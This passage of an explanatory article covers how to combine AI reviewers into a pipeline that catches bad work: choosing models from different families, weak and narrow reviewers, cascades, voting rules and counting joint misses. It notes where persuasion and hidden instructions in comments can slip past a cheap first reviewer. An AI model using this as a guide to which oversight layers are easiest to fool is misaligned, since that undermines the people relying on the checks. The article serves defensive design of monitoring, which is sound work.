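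Choosing a reviewer from a different model family than the writer probably matters more. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 37 models as checkers of solutions and likewise found that checking their own or a close relative's work helped little because they accepted incorrect solutions. If a GPT model writes the code, an operator with one reviewer should prefer one that isn't a GPT model.

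### A weak reviewer that fails differently

If strong models share so many mistakes, a weaker model with different mistakes might make a better partner. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the best test. Its judges chose the better of two responses to general questions (RewardBench) and safety questions (PKU-SafeRLHF). On the general questions, the average correlation between judges' mistakes was 0.42 for frontier judges from different companies, but only 0.07 for a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge.

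| Panel | Average judge, general | Effective votes, general | Majority vote, general | Average judge, safety | Majority vote, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open judges | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% | 65% | 69.0% |
| Six frontier judges | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% | 68% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |

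On the general questions, adding the weak judges to the six frontier ones doubled the effective votes and slightly improved the majority verdict. But the three best judges, with the fewest effective votes in the table, did better than all eleven. On the safety questions, where the frontier judges were hardly more accurate than the small ones, the mixed panel did best. The gaps are 7 of 400 pairs and 10 of 300, so neither ranking is reliable. The results still suggest that a different reviewer is most useful when it is nearly as good as the others.

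Low correlation doesn't by itself make a reviewer useful, since a reviewer that tosses a coin has zero correlation with everyone. Applying the joint-miss formula to the averages for the general questions gives an estimate of how often a second judge would disagree with a frontier judge that is wrong 11% of the time.

| Second judge | Disagrees when the first is wrong | Disagrees when the first is right |
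|---|---|---|
| Small open judge (34% wrong, correlation 0.07) | 57% | 33% |
| Another frontier judge (11% wrong, correlation 0.42) | 52% | 6% |

The weak judge exposes slightly more of the first judge's mistakes than the other frontier judge does, but it also raises five times as many false alarms. Only about 18% of its disagreements would point to a real mistake by the first judge, compared with half of the other frontier judge's. A person or another model has to sort through all the disagreements.

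### Narrow reviewers

A reviewer built for a narrower job might seem more likely to make mistakes that other reviewers don't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive general models. Decision models take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each, without writing any reasoning. The models were tested on essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other work that people had already graded.

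The decision models were good substitutes for the general models. Each was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and the general models cost 16 to 357 times as much. The general models were disappointing as second opinions. On the graded scales, they repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5% of the Decider's, compared with about half if the mistakes had been independent. Some of this overlap may reflect doubtful grades, because the human raters had disagreed among themselves on most of Jev's confident errors.

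One set of essays by language learners was an exception. The Decider matched the human grade up to 51% of the time, about as often as a single human rater did, while the general models did so 14% to 30% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain this result, but it shows that a narrow reviewer can sometimes help a lot.

Training a reviewer against one known fault has a stronger record. The small judges retrained on empty answers almost never accepted one, and they still graded real answers well. Other specialized reviewers achieve low false positive rates by grading harshly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking, cites a 7-billion-parameter maths model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. It also reports that specialized reviewers often miss correct answers written in an unusual form. A model like this can usefully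 flag work for another reviewer, but it rejects too many correct answers to make the final decision.

### Which reviewer should go first?

If every reviewer reads the same material and all must accept it, their order affects the cost but not what gets through. Putting the cheap reviewer first saves the expensive one from reading whatever the cheap one rejects, but the saving may be small. With 900 good submissions and 100 bad ones, a cheap reviewer that accepts 95% of the good work and 20% of the bad passes on 875, so the expensive reviewer reads 12.5% fewer submissions.

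Operators can save more with a cascade, in which the cheap reviewer settles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a second stage. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by replaying their recorded verdicts. On most of the nine sets of work, a cascade matched the best general model for less than half its cost. But when the second stage used inexpensive general models, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight.

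A cascade also gives no second reading to submissions that the cheap reviewer confidently accepts. Suppose the cheap reviewer accepts 20 of 100 bad submissions and is confident about 10 of them. Those 10 get through, whereas the two full layers in the opening example let through 3. A persuader needs to convince only the cheap reviewer, which is the weaker model. The savings that Rao and Callison-Burch report come from ordinary work, where nobody was trying to persuade the judges.

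A pipeline is safer if the cheap reviewer can reject submissions or pass them to the stronger reviewer, but can't accept them by itself. If that costs too much, an operator can let the cheap reviewer accept only low-stakes work and have the stronger reviewer check a random sample of those acceptances.

### What each reviewer should see

The second reviewer should read the original submission without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or summary. A first reviewer that has been wrongly persuaded could mislead the second, as the false expert's note did in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. Opinions also sometimes became more persuasive when small models passed them along.

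Giving reviewers different material may make them more independent than using different brands of model. One code reviewer could read the change with its description and comments, while another reads only the code and the test results. A hidden instruction or false assurance in a comment can't influence a reviewer that never reads it. For maths with a reference solution, one grader could compare the submitted answer with the reference without seeing the question. In the experiment that tried this, judges almost stopped accepting empty answers. But each restriction also withholds information a reviewer may need, such as a comment explaining why strange-looking code is correct.

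Rewording the instructions is a weaker measure. On the general questions, Hossain and colleagues found that judges with the same style of prompt shared no more mistakes than judges with different styles. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with panels less biased when their members differed in other settings as well as in model. But that test measured bias in the scores, which can cancel out across a panel even when its members miss the same bad submissions. In the same experiments, adding a second judge brought the largest improvement, and adding more than three brought little more.

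### When reviewers disagree

The rule for settling disagreements can matter as much as the choice of models. Suppose three independent reviewers each accept 20% of bad work and reject 5% of good work.

| Rule for accepting | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two accept | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| At least one accepts | 48.8% | 0.01% |

If the three always made the same mistakes, every rule would give 20% and 5%. Real panels fall somewhere between.

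Many AI judges lean towards accepting, so a majority vote can reproduce their shared leniency. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 lenient models as checkers of other models' output. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs. Rejecting an output whenever at least four of the 14 models objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. More than two thirds of the invalid outputs still got through, and no voting rule can catch those that every reviewer accepts.

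*Checking the Checkers* reports that answers on which automatic checkers disagreed were mostly wrong, which is a reason not to accept answers by default when the vote is close. But rejecting them by default would discard some correct answers. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) found that seven judges of computer code wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close, compared with 7.5% in clear cases. The judges also accepted 53.6% of incorrect programs in close cases. Another vote from a similar model adds little in these cases, but running the program or asking a person who knows the subject provides evidence that the panel didn't have.

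Some disagreements between reviewers only reflect different standards. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three frontier judges checked the same assertions and passed 41.7%, 53.6% and 63.5% of them. If an assertion needed all three judges to pass it, the panel could pass at most 41.7%. An operator should compare the reviewers' overall pass rates on work of known quality before treating each split vote as a warning.

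### Counting joint misses

An operator needs to know what share of bad submissions gets through the whole pipeline, and the direct way to measure this is to submit work already known to be bad. The test set should include ordinary mistakes and the kinds of persuasion the pipeline is likely to face, along with good work to measure false rejections. Every reviewer should judge every item, even those an earlier layer would have stopped, because otherwise the operator can't tell how often reviewers miss the same bad submissions.

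If none of n bad submissions gets through, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A test of 100 submissions with no misses is therefore barely enough to rule out a rate of 3%, and ruling out 1% takes about 300. The test should also report each type of attack separately. Hossain and colleagues altered the labels in one data set so that a susceptible group of judges failed together. The apparent number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the share of correct verdicts among those with strong agreement fell to 79%.

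Asking a reviewer about the same item repeatedly is a poor substitute for testing it on items with known answers. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes a method that infers a checker's error rates from how consistently it accepts the same item, so a reviewer that accepts the same bad work every time looks reliable. The method underestimated the false positive rate for all eight versions of Qwen tested, by 16 to 31 percentage points.

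Where labels are scarce, Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check. They show each reviewer a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both reviewers accept both claims, they must have shared a mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is true. Suppose two reviewers both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those 6 but misses the other 4, in which both reviewers accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The result is a minimum count of shared mistakes, so zero doesn't show that the pipeline is safe. The check also suits factual claims about code or content much better than essays, which have no exact opposite.

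These measurements go out of date when an operator changes a model. In the competition's reruns, 45% of the saved attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.
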